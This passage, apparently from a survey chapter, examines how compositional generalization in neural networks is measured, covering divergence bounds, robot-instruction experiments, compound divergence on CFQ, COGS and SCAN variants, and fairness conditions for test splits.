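The class in the second row also contains "triangle, unless it is blue". This is perhaps surprising, because a model that adds up separate contributions from colour and shape sounds compositional. Suppose triangles score 1, other shapes −2, blue −2 and other colours 0. The total is then positive for red and green triangles and negative for everything else. Limiting how parts interact therefore does not necessarily remove the pair of rules that causes the problem.

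For functions of shape alone, the bound is far too pessimistic. A function with no training errors must output "yes" for red and green triangles, and because its output doesn't depend on colour, it must also output "yes" for blue ones. Its test risk is zero, yet the bound allows 3/4. The bound is this loose because the divergence covers all pairs of functions, including those that do badly in training. A guarantee that bounds test risk by a constant times the training risk, like the one Netanyahu and colleagues prove under their own assumptions, would give zero here.

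Shrinking the class can also raise λ. Suppose blue triangles were an exception, with "no" as the correct answer. The best function of shape alone would then output "no" for everything, with an error of 1/4 in training and none in testing, so λ would be 1/4. A richer class could represent the exception and reduce λ to zero, but it would also readmit the pair of functions that makes the divergence large.

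In practice nobody can compute the bound for a neural network, because the divergence is a maximum over all pairs of networks and λ requires test labels. A search that misses the worst pair underestimates the divergence, so the result may not be an upper bound. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, list 25 bounds of this type and note that none of the original papers computed the full value of its bound. They then evaluated four bounds on two image tasks, one with handwritten digits and one with X-rays. All four exceeded 1, the largest possible error, but some became informative after Breitholtz and Johansson used part of the training data to set up the analysis. Even those tasks were favourable cases, because the training support covered the test support, which is deliberately not true of a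 compositional test.

### Three sources of shift in robot instructions

*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* applies a bound of this kind to instructions with several slots. In its main task, a simulated robot arm puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which gives 64 combinations. The whole instruction is l, one slot is l_i, and the other slots are l₋ᵢ. At each moment, the context z consists of camera images and the state of the arm, and the demonstration supplies an action a. The loss measures how well the trained network, or policy, reproduces the demonstrated actions.

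The joint probability of an instruction, a context and an action is a product of three factors: the probability of l_i, the probability of l₋ᵢ given l_i, and the probability of (z, a) given the whole instruction. Replacing the test factors with the training factors one at a time splits the shift part exactly into three pieces. If the loss lies between 0 and M, each piece is at most M times an L1 distance:

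$$|R_q - R_p| \le M\Big(\|q(l_i) - p(l_i)\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{p}\|q(l_{-i}\mid l_i) - p(l_{-i}\mid l_i)\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{p}\|q(z,a\mid l) - p(z,a\mid l)\|_1\Big)$$

The study calls the three distances marginal instruction shift, instruction-compositional shift and context-action shift. Marginal shift is large if, for example, one button is rare in training and common in testing. Compositional shift is large if familiar buttons go with unfamiliar pairs of object and container in testing. Context-action shift is large if the same instruction leads to different scenes or actions in testing. This last term averages over training instructions only. If the same motion planner demonstrates every task, the term is zero, and the new scenes that come with new instructions count under compositional shift.

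**Sixteen tasks out of 64.** The study's best-known design trains on 16 tasks chosen so that every pairing of values from two slots occurs exactly once. One way to build such a set is to number the objects, containers and buttons from 0 to 3 and let the button be the remainder of object plus container after division by 4. Let training be uniform over the 16 tasks and testing uniform over all 64. Each object, container and button then has probability 1/4 in both, so the marginal term is zero. Given a particular object, training covers 4 of the 16 pairs of container and button with probability 1/4 each, while testing gives all 16 pairs probability 1/16. The compositional term is

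$$4\left(\tfrac14 - \tfrac1{16}\right) + 12 \cdot \tfrac1{16} = 1.5$$

out of a maximum of 2. With no context-action shift, the bound on the shift part is 1.5M. But a loss between 0 and M can't produce a difference larger than M in the first place. The exact average over seen and unseen tasks does better than this bound: the shift part is 3/4 of the difference between the two risks, so it is at most 0.75M.

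The robot policy trained on 16 of the 64 tasks succeeded on 78.2% of attempts at the 48 unseen tasks. A policy trained on all 64 succeeded on 78.6% of attempts overall. This is nearly the comparison that *WILDS* recommends, with a model trained on the test combinations. By this comparison, leaving out three quarters of the tasks barely lowered the success rate.

The two percentages are success rates, but the bound applies to loss. The loss compares single actions with a demonstration, while success requires a whole sequence of actions to work, and an early slip can put the arm in a position that no demonstration contains. The study also measured loss directly, on 1,000 demonstrations of unseen tasks, for policies trained on 4, 8 and 16 tasks. The L1 distance in the table depends only on the number of training tasks, B, and equals 2(1 − B/64).

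| Training tasks | L1 distance between training and test instructions | Loss on training tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.875 | 0.00648 | 0.03421 | 0.83% |
| 8 | 1.75 | 0.00663 | 0.01548 | 23.93% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 0.00667 | 0.00756 | 82.29% |

The in-distribution loss hardly changed, so a trainer who watched only that loss could not have told a policy that almost never works on new tasks from one that usually does. The difference between the two losses shrank by a factor of about 31, from 0.02773 to 0.00089, while the L1 distance fell by only a fifth. The loss on unseen tasks roughly halved at each step, but success rose by 23 points at the first step and 58 at the second.

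The bound does not reflect this improvement because, for a loss measured on demonstrations, nothing inside its brackets depends on the policy. It gives the same value for a network that has learned to attend to the relevant slot and for one that has memorized whole instructions. Ben-David and colleagues raised this objection to the L1 distance.

Each task has three pairs of values (object and container, object and button, container and button), and the number of an unseen task's pairs that had occurred in training was a better predictor of success. For a given number of training tasks, success generally rose with this count, most clearly with 12 training tasks or fewer. The study takes this as support for its bound because, it argues, covering more pairs reduces the compositional term. But with uniform sampling and balanced marginals, that term depends only on the number of training tasks.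 Sixteen training tasks in which object and container always have the same number, combined with every button, would also give 1.5, even though they include only 4 of the 16 pairs of object and container.

A large shift part might mean that the robot can't perform some movement in the new task, or that it can perform every movement but picks the wrong one. To find out which, the researchers first trained a policy on only four tasks: object 0 with container 0 and button 0, object 1 with container 1 and button 1, and so on. It did well on those but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. They then briefly trained it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success on the 60 rose to 54.7%. A policy trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. The researchers conclude that the first policy already had the skills but lacked "instruction steering",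 the ability to choose the right skill for an unfamiliar instruction.

That reading is reasonable, since 64 demonstrations are few for teaching a robot to grasp and place objects. But the 54.7% does not measure compositional generalization, because by then the policy had seen every combination once. The extra training also lowered success on the original four tasks, and when the starting policy had already learned from the 16-task design, it could lower success on the unseen tasks too.

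### Hiding the other slots from the policy

If a policy goes wrong because irrelevant slots distract it, one solution is to hide those slots. The study calls this a stage-wise modular policy. A separate component works out which stage the task has reached, and the policy receives only the part of the instruction for that stage, such as the button while it is pressing. The corresponding bound adds up the stages i, each with its own maximum loss Mᵢ:

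$$|R_q - R_p| \le \sum_i M_i\Big(\|q(l_i) - p(l_i)\|_1 + \mathbb{E}_{p}\|q(z,a\mid l_i) - p(z,a\mid l_i)\|_1\Big)$$

The compositional term is gone, but some of the shift may have moved into the images. While the robot presses a button, its camera can still show which object is in which container. If the images reveal this pair completely, then at that stage the images for a given button differ between training and testing at least as much as the pairs do. The hidden slots therefore still affect the policy through its input images. Whether they do harm depends on how the policy processes those images, which the bound again does not cover.

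In the experiments, the researchers identified the stage from the simulator's record of where everything was. With this information, the modular policy did well on unseen tasks even when training covered few combinations, and it had a smaller shift part than a policy that received the whole instruction.

The method showed its limits on a second kind of task, in which the robot has to put one object into any container and then a second object into a different, named container. To choose the first container correctly, the robot has to know where the second object will go. The modular policy doesn't have that information during the first placement, and more training data can't supply it. A policy that receives the whole instruction can learn that the containers must differ, and with suitable training tasks it put both objects in the same container much less often.

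Which tasks are suitable depends on the constraint. One experiment trained a robot on 12 of 36 tasks. The researchers kept the number of training tasks fixed but varied how many of the 12 possible pairings of first object and second container those tasks included, using all 12, then 9, 6 and 4. With more pairings, the robot performed better on unseen tasks and broke the constraint less often. It performed worse on the training tasks, probably because each pairing had fewer demonstrations. The in-distribution part of the error therefore rose as the error on unseen tasks fell, and the training set with the highest in-distribution success was the worst one for new combinations. The L1 distance between training and test instructions was 4/3 in all four conditions.

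Part of the robot's difficulty with these tasks came from ambiguous instructions rather than shift. Several containers are usually acceptable for the first object, so demonstrations of the same instruction differ. In a simpler task with one object and one container, leaving the container out of the instruction reduced success from about 71% to 50%.

### When the shift part is negative

The identity does not require R_q(f) to be larger than R_p(f). The robot researchers also collected human demonstrations for a task with 27 combinations and trained a policy on 9 of them. The policy succeeded on 11.67% of attempts at the training tasks and 12.96% at the unseen ones. Measured by failure rate, the shift part is slightly negative, although the difference is small enough to be noise. A shift part near zero only indicates that a model performs about equally well on both distributions. It may perform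 poorly on both, as this policy does.

A much larger negative value appears in *PĀŅINI* (Debnath and Choudhury, 2026), a paper on grammars for robot skills and robot bodies. A skill in their grammar is a sequence of steps such as approach, grasp, lift and place. They trained a transformer on 600 sequences to predict the geometry of the robot's movements, and tested it on sequences with the steps in new orders. Over five training runs, the mean squared error averaged 0.0612 on fresh sequences from the training distribution and 0.0124 on sequences with new orders, and it was lower on the new orders in every run.

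Debnath and Choudhury first ruled out length as the reason the held-out sequences were easier. The training kinds had 3 to 5 steps, and the held-out kinds had 4 or 8. Among sequences of exactly four steps, the gap was even larger, with an error of 0.1705 on the training kinds and 0.0118 on the held-out kinds. The cause was a single operation, rotating a tool, which is hard to predict because its axis is random in each scene. It occurred in one kind of training sequence and in no held-out sequence. In a sample of 100 training-type sequences, the error was 0.1806 for those with a rotation and 0.0010 for those without.

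Cai and colleagues' split separates the two effects if each sequence is described only by whether it contains a rotation. Training and testing then share only the sequences without one. Moving from all training sequences to those without a rotation changes the error by 0.0010 − 0.0612 = −0.0602. Moving from familiar orders to new orders, again without rotations, changes it by 0.0124 − 0.0010 = +0.0114. Together these make the observed shift part of −0.0488. The sizes are approximate because the figure of 0.0010 comes from a smaller sample than the averages. Still, new orders seem to have raised the error about twelvefold, and the overall error fell only because the test sequences had no rotations, which are hard.

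Most definitions of a compositional test allow this because they do not require every part in training to occur in the test. Wiedemer and colleagues require each slot to range over the same values in training and test, which would have excluded the design. Debnath and Choudhury recommend putting a rotation in the held-out set as well.

The sign also depends on the loss. In a second experiment, the same kind of network predicted where the parts of a robot's body go. Training bodies had 3 to 6 legs with one or two segments each, and held-out bodies had 7 or 8 legs with three segments each. The error rose from 0.0002 on familiar bodies to 0.043 on held-out ones, though this test involves larger bodies as well as new combinations. In both experiments, the network also had to identify the grammar rule behind each step. It scored 100% on both familiar and held-out examples, so the shift part is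 zero for that output.

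## Measuring how far combinations have shifted

The L1 distance predicted success poorly in the robot experiments partly because it treats each whole instruction as a separate item, whether or not its pairs of object, container and button have occurred in training. In 2019, Keysers and colleagues had developed a finer comparison for language data, which measures separately how much the frequencies of parts and the frequencies of combinations differ between training and test. They argue that in a good compositional test the first difference is small and the second is large, so that unfamiliar parts can't explain a failure. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) calls such tests fair because the individual rules are about equally common in both sets.

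### From rules to two divergences

The method requires a record of how each example was constructed, which rarely exists for text that people wrote. Keysers and colleagues therefore built a program that generates English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, and pairs each question with a database query that retrieves the answer. Their data set, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), has 239,357 questions. A typical one is "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for the names of films. The model receives the question and has to write the query.

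The program produces each question by applying a sequence of rules from a set of 443. One rule supplies the word "directed", another joins a verb phrase to its object, and others translate "directed" into the database's term. Each rule is an *atom*, which corresponds to a part. The rule applications for a question form a graph, with an arrow from each application to those that depend on it. A *compound*, which corresponds to a combination, is a subgraph made up of some of these applications and the arrows between them.

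One question therefore contains many compounds of different sizes. Smaller subgraphs recur from question to question, so it makes sense to compare how often they occur. No two questions in CFQ are the same, even with the names blanked out, so counting only whole questions would give even a random split the largest possible divergence.

Overlapping subgraphs can lead to counting the same thing twice. If a small subgraph occurs only inside one particular larger one, it adds no information, and Keysers and colleagues give it weight 0. In general, they find the larger subgraph that most often contains the small one, and subtract from 1 the fraction of the small one's occurrences that fall inside it. If that fraction is 60%, the weight is 0.4. To keep the calculation manageable, they start from a large sample of subgraphs and keep those with the highest total weight.

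They then compare the frequencies with the *Chernoff coefficient*. Let pₖ be the frequency of item k in training and qₖ its frequency in the test:

$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that share no items. Each divergence is 1 minus the coefficient, with α = 0.5 for atoms and α = 0.1 for compounds:

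$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}), \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(\text{compounds})$$

An exponent of 0.5 treats training and test symmetrically. With an exponent of 0.1, the training frequency matters much less, provided it isn't zero. Suppose one compound makes up the whole test set but only 1% of training. The coefficient is 0.01^0.5 = 0.10 with an exponent of 0.5 and 0.01^0.1 = 0.63 with an exponent of 0.1, so the divergences are 0.90 and 0.37. If the compound never occurs in training, both divergences are 1. Keysers and colleagues chose the small exponent because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training than about whether its training and test frequencies match.

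### The grid by hand

The grid of colours and shapes can serve as a tiny data set with one picture of each kind. The atoms are the three colours and three shapes, and the compounds are the colour-shape pairs, all with weight 1. This leaves out the joining rule that every picture shares. Training has the usual eight kinds, and the test has all nine.

Each picture contributes two atoms, so training contains 16: three each of red, green, circle and square, and two each of blue and triangle. In the test, each atom has a frequency of 1/6. This gives

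$$D_A = 1 - \left(4\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}} + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{16}\cdot\tfrac{1}{6}}\right) \approx 0.004$$

$$D_C = 1 - 8\left(\tfrac18\right)^{0.1}\left(\tfrac19\right)^{0.9} \approx 0.10$$

The blue triangle contributes nothing to the second sum because its training frequency is zero. The same arithmetic for two other tests gives:

| Training | Test | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
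|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds | All nine kinds | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| Eight kinds | Blue triangles only | 0.50 | 1 |
| Six kinds off the diagonal | Three kinds on the diagonal | 0 | 1 |

A test containing only blue triangles has the highest possible compound divergence, but it also has a large atom divergence, since blue makes up an eighth of the atoms in training and half of them in the test. By Keysers and colleagues' standard, this test is flawed because it changes how often the parts appear as well as how they are combined, whereas the diagonal split changes only the combinations.

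CFQ has no obvious diagonal, so a program has to search for a suitable split. It starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to them in turn. At each step it picks the example that keeps both divergences as close as possible to their targets. Occasionally it removes an example, which makes it less likely to get stuck with a poor split. The first pick is random, so repeated runs produce different splits.

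For their hardest tests, Keysers and colleagues made compound divergence as large as they could while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Three such splits of CFQ reached compound divergences between 0.69 and 0.71. An older kind of test puts all questions with the same query pattern on one side of the split, so training and test share no query patterns. Its compound divergence on CFQ is only 0.008, presumably because smaller pieces of those patterns still appear on both sides.

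### Results on CFQ, then and later

Keysers and colleagues trained three kinds of network from scratch on about 96,000 questions and tested each on about 12,000. They counted an answer as correct only if the whole query matched. They had tuned the networks' settings on a random split so that the harder test sets could not influence the tuning.

| Network | Random split | Maximum-divergence splits |
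|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

The random split was an easy test, in which about 70% of the question patterns had already occurred in training. On SCAN, the same method produced splits on which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 1 and 6%.

The researchers also built splits with intermediate divergences, in steps of 0.1, with at least three splits at each step. Compound divergence accounted for most of the variation in accuracy, with an R² between 0.81 and 0.88 for the three networks. The ratio of example lengths had an R² of only 0.11 to 0.22, although length was an obvious alternative explanation because the maximum-divergence splits have shorter examples in training than in the test.

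All three networks got the question about the male film director wrong in every run. The training set has 1,432 questions that join two verb phrases in this way and 909 that join two objects, but none that do both. One network wrote a query that checked whether the director had edited M0 and directed both films, which left out the editing of M1. More training questions of the same sort would probably not have helped much, because the gains from extra data had nearly levelled off by 80,000 questions.

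These figures are now out of date. Fu and Liu fine-tuned the two language models from their SCAN experiments on the same three splits. Average accuracy was 78.7% for the smaller model and 81.1% for the larger. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded whole correct queries or correct pieces of them, then raised the averages to 80.8% and 83.9%. Larger and newer models may well do better still.

The splits did not change between 2019 and 2026, so their compound divergence is still about 0.7. That number compares only the training and test sets. It does not account for pretraining data, which for the newer models probably included English questions and database queries, and perhaps CFQ itself.

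### Equal divergence, unequal difficulty

Even for a single model, splits with the same compound divergence can differ greatly in difficulty. On the first maximum-divergence split of CFQ, the 2019 networks scored between 29 and 37%, but their averages over all three splits were below 20%. Their average on the other two splits, which have almost exactly the same divergence, must therefore have been less than half their score on the first. Fu and Liu's larger model, before reinforcement learning, scored 91.0% on the first split, 74.9% on the second and 77.4% on the third.

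*Compositional Generalization in Dependency Parsing* (2021) reports a wider spread of scores for Stanza, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. On three splits with a compound divergence of 0.7, its whole-sentence score ranged from 96.57% to 56.76%, compared with 99.89% on a random split. Different splits were also hard for Stanza than for a model that had to write queries.

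*Unobserved Local Structures Make Compositional Generalization Hard* (2022) suggests part of the explanation. It predicts how hard each test example is from the example's small structures that never occurred in training, then averages the predictions over the split. On two data sets, with 124 and 50 splits, these averages followed the models' accuracy more closely than compound divergence did. Comparing frequencies across a whole split can apparently miss that a particular unseen structure is involved in many of the errors.

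Compound divergence is also hard to apply to ordinary data, because nobody knows which rules produced a human-written question. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) therefore defines compounds from the target queries alone. In a query for the longest river, for example, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. The paper also relaxes the condition on atoms, requiring only that each one occur at least once in training. The method works on human-written questions, but it can't measure novelty in how they are phrased.

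### Accuracy that rises with divergence

Moisio and colleagues found experiments in which higher compound divergence goes with higher accuracy. Raising it should lower accuracy if it captures the main difficulty of compositional generalization, as Keysers and colleagues suggested. Moisio and colleagues were studying *type diversity*, the number of different constructions that can build a phrase of one grammatical type. "A cat" and "the mice" are both built from a determiner plus a noun, so adding more nouns to a training set of such phrases would not raise its type diversity for noun phrases. Adding "a cat on a mat" would, because it comes from a different construction.

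Their first experiments used COGS, a 2020 data set for translating English sentences into logical formulas. In one of its tests, noun phrases with a prepositional phrase appear only as objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but as subjects in the test ("The pizza in the oven burned"). Small Transformers had scored about 0% on this test. Some researchers don't consider it fair, but the experiments show how much the result depends on the rest of the training data.

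Wu and colleagues had already raised accuracy on this test by adding participial phrases to the training data, as in "A man painting the spaceship froze". They attributed the gain to surface details, namely that the new sentences put words and numbered variables into orders that the test requires. Moisio and colleagues checked this explanation by adding the phrases only to subjects. If word order in the subject were the reason for the gain, accuracy should still have risen.

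| Participial phrases in training | With their own label in the formula | With the same label as prepositional phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| In subjects only | 0.2% | 81.8% |
| In subjects and objects | 32.0% | 83.8% |

When both kinds of phrase have the same label, "painting" is in effect another preposition. The training data then contains the tested structure in subject position, and only the words differ. With separate labels, the new phrases help only if they also occur in objects, as the prepositional phrases do. Moisio and colleagues suggest that this overlap lets the model infer that both are noun phrases and can go in the same places.

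They then rebuilt COGS with a slightly different formula notation and enriched the training data step by step. Each row of the next table includes all the additions from the rows above it, and each score is the average over 12 training runs.

| Training data | Accuracy on prepositional phrases in subjects |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, prepositional phrases in objects | 1.7% |
| + participial phrases in subjects | 6.2% |
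| + participial phrases in objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

None of the training sets contains the tested structure. The amount of training data doesn't explain the rise either, because the training set in the first row already includes 60% more sentences of the original kinds, which makes it as large as the largest enriched set. A further check added verb tenses, which increase variety but introduce no new noun phrases. The resulting gain was small and well within the variation between runs.

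The table is weaker evidence about the individual steps. Moisio and colleagues made the additions in only one order, so relative clauses might have contributed less if they had been added first. The runs also varied, with a standard deviation of 18 points in the row for relative clauses, though the overall trend is much larger than that.

Their SCAN experiments with nonsense verbs, mentioned earlier, were part of a more controlled test with 120 training sets, all but one nearly equal in size. The sets differed in the number of extra verbs (0 to 90), extra ways of combining a verb with a direction (0 to 90), and extra ways of arranging three phrases (0 to 16). They held out one member of each type, including it in training only in its simplest use. The test sets stayed the same throughout. Accuracy on the two held-out structures rose from almost nothing to roughly 60 to 90% as their own type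 became more diverse, the same pattern as for "jump", although earlier studies had found structures much harder than words.

Compound divergence and accuracy both rose with type diversity. For the held-out verb, their correlation was 0.94, which Moisio and colleagues describe as a mean over 24 data sets. The other two types have 24 settings (6 × 4), so each correlation presumably covers the five levels of verb diversity. For the two kinds of structure, the mean correlations were 0.96 and 0.89.

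These data sets don't follow the 2019 method, which keeps atom divergence at or below 0.02. Adding constructions also changes the frequencies of the atoms, and atom divergence correlated with accuracy too, at 0.84 for the held-out verb. The experiments therefore arguably lack the original method's main safeguard, which exists because a shift in atoms should make a test harder. In these experiments, however, accuracy tended to be higher when the atoms had shifted more.

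### One number for two changes

The grid shows how both findings can be true. In the original split, with eight kinds in training and all nine in the test, compound divergence is 0.10. Also removing red circles from training raises it. So does keeping the original eight kinds and adding pictures in six new colours, each in all three shapes, which makes 26 training kinds. The test stays the same in both cases.

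| Training | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Test kinds absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight kinds | 0.004 | 0.10 | 1 of 9 |
| Seven kinds, without red circles | 0.005 | 0.20 | 2 of 9 |
| Eight kinds plus six new colours | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 of 9 |

Compound divergence doubles in both cases. In the first, the model has to generalize to twice as many kinds. In the second, the gap is the same as before, but the training pictures include six more colours that each appear with every shape. The divergence still rises because each familiar kind drops from 1/8 of the training pictures to 1/26, which moves the training frequencies further from the test frequencies.

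This dilution enters the formula through the factor p^0.1. As the exponent approaches 0, the factor approaches 1 for every combination that occurs in training, and the divergence approaches the share of the test that training doesn't cover. This share is q(U) from the split between seen and unseen inputs. It is 1/9, 2/9 and 1/9 for the three rows, so it would distinguish the harder test from the broader training set. With an exponent of 0.1, the divergence is close to the uncovered share, but the difference between them matters when enough variety is added to training.

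In CFQ, a higher compound divergence mostly meant that more of the test's combinations were missing from training, whereas in Moisio and colleagues' data sets it meant that training contained more constructions. They conclude that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure of how compositional a split is. The 2019 correlation still holds for the splits and networks it was measured on, but a reader who knows only that a split has a compound divergence of 0.7 can't tell which of the two changes led to that value.

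They also object that the calculation leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs. If each of the nine kinds of picture had an arbitrary one-word name, such as "dax" for blue triangles, both divergences would stay the same, but knowing the other eight names would not help with predicting the ninth.

CFQ partly avoids this problem because its rules generate the question and the query together. Keysers and colleagues also made sure each rule works the same way in every context, which prevents exceptions like "dax". The safeguard therefore comes from the data's design, and the divergence is informative only to someone who already knows the task is compositional. Moisio and colleagues acknowledge that users of the method normally assume it is.

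### Variety as a measure of difficulty

Wold and colleagues measure the variety of the training data directly. Their commands, based on SCAN, consist of two shorter commands joined by "and" or "after", with eight possible verbs. In training commands with "and", one verb never occurs in the first half, though it does occur in the second. In the test it always occurs in the first half. (For "after", the halves swap roles.) The proposed measure of difficulty is the entropy of the verbs in the second half during training:

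$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

H is 0 bits if the second half always contains the same verb, and 3 bits if all eight verbs are equally common there. The restricted verb never appears in the first half during training, whatever the value of H, so the test always requires a new combination.

Recurrent networks, convolutional networks and Transformers all did poorly at low entropy and well at high entropy. The number of distinct training examples made little difference. At the same entropy, a Transformer did about as well with 3,000 as with 6,000. Like the COGS results, this suggests that a model learns to treat verbs as interchangeable when it has seen many of them in the same position.

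In these data, however, more variety means less divergence. If we count only the verbs in the second half, which are equally common in the test, the compound-divergence formula gives 0.85 at 0 bits and 0 at 3 bits. Accuracy rose with variety in both sets of experiments, but here it rose as divergence fell, whereas in Moisio and colleagues' variants it rose with divergence.

Entropy is also a limited measure, because training sets with the same entropy can lead to different accuracy. Wold and colleagues raised entropy in two ways, by making the verb frequencies more even and by adding verbs to the second half of the command one at a time. At 2 bits, the first method has all eight verbs in the second half, with one taking about 63% of the cases, while the second has four verbs occurring equally often and the other four never occurring. The Transformer's accuracy was close to 100% with the first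 method and around 80% with the second. A likely reason is that, with the second method, half of the test commands have a verb in the second half that never appeared there in training.

When the size of the training set is fixed, adding the wrong kind of variety can even lower accuracy. In Moisio and colleagues' SCAN experiments with 90 extra verbs, accuracy on the held-out verb fell from 93% to 76% when they also added 90 ways of combining verbs with directions, which left fewer examples of each construction.

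A fourth model in Wold and colleagues' study solved the task at every entropy level, including 0 bits. Its architecture already treats verbs as interchangeable, so it didn't have to learn this from the data. Low entropy is therefore an obstacle only for models that have to learn that verbs are interchangeable.

### Whether the tests rank models alike

A weaker requirement is that tests of the same ability should rank models similarly. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, compared 18 splits of four data sets using six kinds of model, with only some of the models pretrained on other text. For each of the 153 pairs of splits, they calculated how similarly the two splits ranked the models, on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

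The average agreement between two splits' rankings of the six models was 0.22. At that level, about nine of the 15 pairs of models come out in the same order on both splits, and about six in the opposite order. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the threshold for high agreement. Random variation accounts for some of the disagreement, but repeated runs on the same split had an average agreement of 0.76.

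Splits made with the same method did not always rank models similarly. The three maximum-divergence splits of SCAN all have a compound divergence of about 0.74, yet no two of them agreed enough to reach the threshold. This is partly because several models scored around 1% on all three, which makes their order close to arbitrary. Across the whole study, splits from the same data set agreed slightly more (0.38) than splits that used the same method on different data sets (0.32). Several of the ten high values came from pairing a random split with a compositional one, which suggests that model rankings on those compositional splits largely reflected general ability.

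Pretraining also affected the rankings. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words with random strings of letters, which leaves the structure of the task unchanged. Only the pretrained models did much worse, so part of their success had come from familiarity with the words.

### What a better measure would include

A better measure would count the combinations in the test set that are missing from training, so that adding training material doesn't make the test look harder. It would also have to count combinations of the right size. Whole inputs are too large, because almost all of them are new even in a random split, and single parts are too small. Unobserved local structures have worked well as a predictor, which suggests starting with fairly small groups of parts.

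Coverage would be the same for the original grid and the one with six extra colours, although the second offers more evidence that colours and shapes combine freely. A second number would therefore have to measure how many different items fill the same role as the held-out one and how evenly they occur. The COGS results show that the roles also have to overlap, since participial phrases with their own label hardly helped the model as long as they never occurred where prepositional phrases did.

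The measure would also need to use the outputs, at least enough to check that a part contributes the same thing in each combination. It would have to depend on the learner too, including what it learned in pretraining, since the same split can be hard for one model and trivial for another. Ben-David and colleagues' divergence depends on the learner, but nobody can compute it for a neural network. Compound divergence is easy to compute because it depends only on the data, but that also means it can't distinguish a model that treats all verbs alike from one that hasn't yet learned to.

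## Whether the training data settle the right answer

Under covariate shift, the same rule turns inputs into outputs in training and in testing. That leaves open which rule it is, and several may fit the training data. Take two inputs, a and b, which can each be 0 or 1. Training covers three of the four combinations:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a = 1 | 1 | held out |

If the rule is addition, the missing output is 2. If it is exclusive-or, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, the missing output is 0. Both rules fit all three training cells.

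In the new table, someone who has only the training data cannot be sure which answer is right. In the example with the models f and g, it was clear that "blue triangle" was the right label for a blue triangle, but the training data did not reveal g's mistake.

Suppose training covers the three seen cells equally often and the test consists only of the fourth. The L1 distance is then 2, the compound divergence 1 and the atom divergence 0.42. These numbers depend only on how often each input occurs, so they are the same for addition and exclusive-or. Both cases also satisfy the definition of covariate shift. The best joint error λ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound can differ between the two rules, but computing it requires the label of the fourth cell, which is the answer we are trying to determine.

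No learner can do well under both addition and exclusive-or, because it receives the same three examples either way. Its probabilities of answering 2 and 0 for the fourth cell add up to at most 1. If each rule is correct half the time, its average accuracy on that cell can't exceed 50%, however many copies of the other three cells it trains on. A person might choose addition if the outputs were counts of apples, and exclusive-or if they described a stairway light with two switches, but that knowledge comes from outside the table. Theorems that guarantee the correct answer for the fourth cell have to exclude the rival rules by assumption.

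A network is also more likely to learn some rules than others, as an experiment by Li illustrates. The experiment used the three-digit task from earlier, which applies exclusive-or twice, and left out the inputs 100 and 110. In each of 25 runs, an ordinary fully connected network got all six training inputs right and both held-out inputs wrong. Since there are only two possible outputs, it must have answered 0 for 100 and 1 for 110. Those answers fit another rule that is correct on every training input: if the first digit is 1, output the second digit; otherwise, output the exclusive-or of the last two.

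A second network, built to combine the first two digits before using the third, got both held-out inputs right in every run, but only when Li also added noise and a penalty that removed redundant information from the intermediate result. Without them, it failed as the ordinary network had.

### A lookup table as the standard of fairness

If the training data leave the answer open, it may be unfair to mark a model down for choosing the wrong one. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) turned this worry into a formal condition in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They describe a task as a tree of functions, in which each function takes the results from the level below and the top one produces the answer. Their baseline learner knows the shape of the tree, receives the correct result at every level during training, and stores each function's inputs and outputs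 in a lookup table. A training set is fair if this learner then gets every possible input right, which it will if each function has received all its possible inputs during training.

Their small example has eight logical sentences of the form "if A, then B". A is true or false, and B applies either "not" or "same" to a truth value ("same" leaves it unchanged). Four sentences make a fair training set:

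| Training sentence | Value of B | Value of the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| if true, then same(false) | false | false |
| if true, then not(false) | true | true |
| if false, then not(true) | false | true |
| if false, then same(true) | true | true |

The training sentences do not include "if true, then not(true)". The learner looks up not(true) and gets false, then looks up "if true, then false" and gets false, which is correct. Half the sentences are enough because different versions of B can have the same truth value, and "if" depends only on that value.

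The table with the missing fourth cell fails the condition if its tree has a single function, because that function never receives the pair (1, 1) in training. Taken literally, the condition also excludes the blue triangle if one function joins the colour word to the shape word, because that function has no stored entry for "blue" with "triangle". The test becomes fair if the two words count as separate outputs, each with its own table. So whether a test counts as fair depends on how the designer divides up the task.

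Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger fair test, in which a network had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "no" and "not" in ways that interact. The lookup-table learner solved the task perfectly. Four standard networks, trained on 500,000 examples with the intermediate results supplied, scored between 47 and 54%, against 33% for guessing. Two networks that processed the two sentences together, pairing their matching phrases, reached 80 and 90%.

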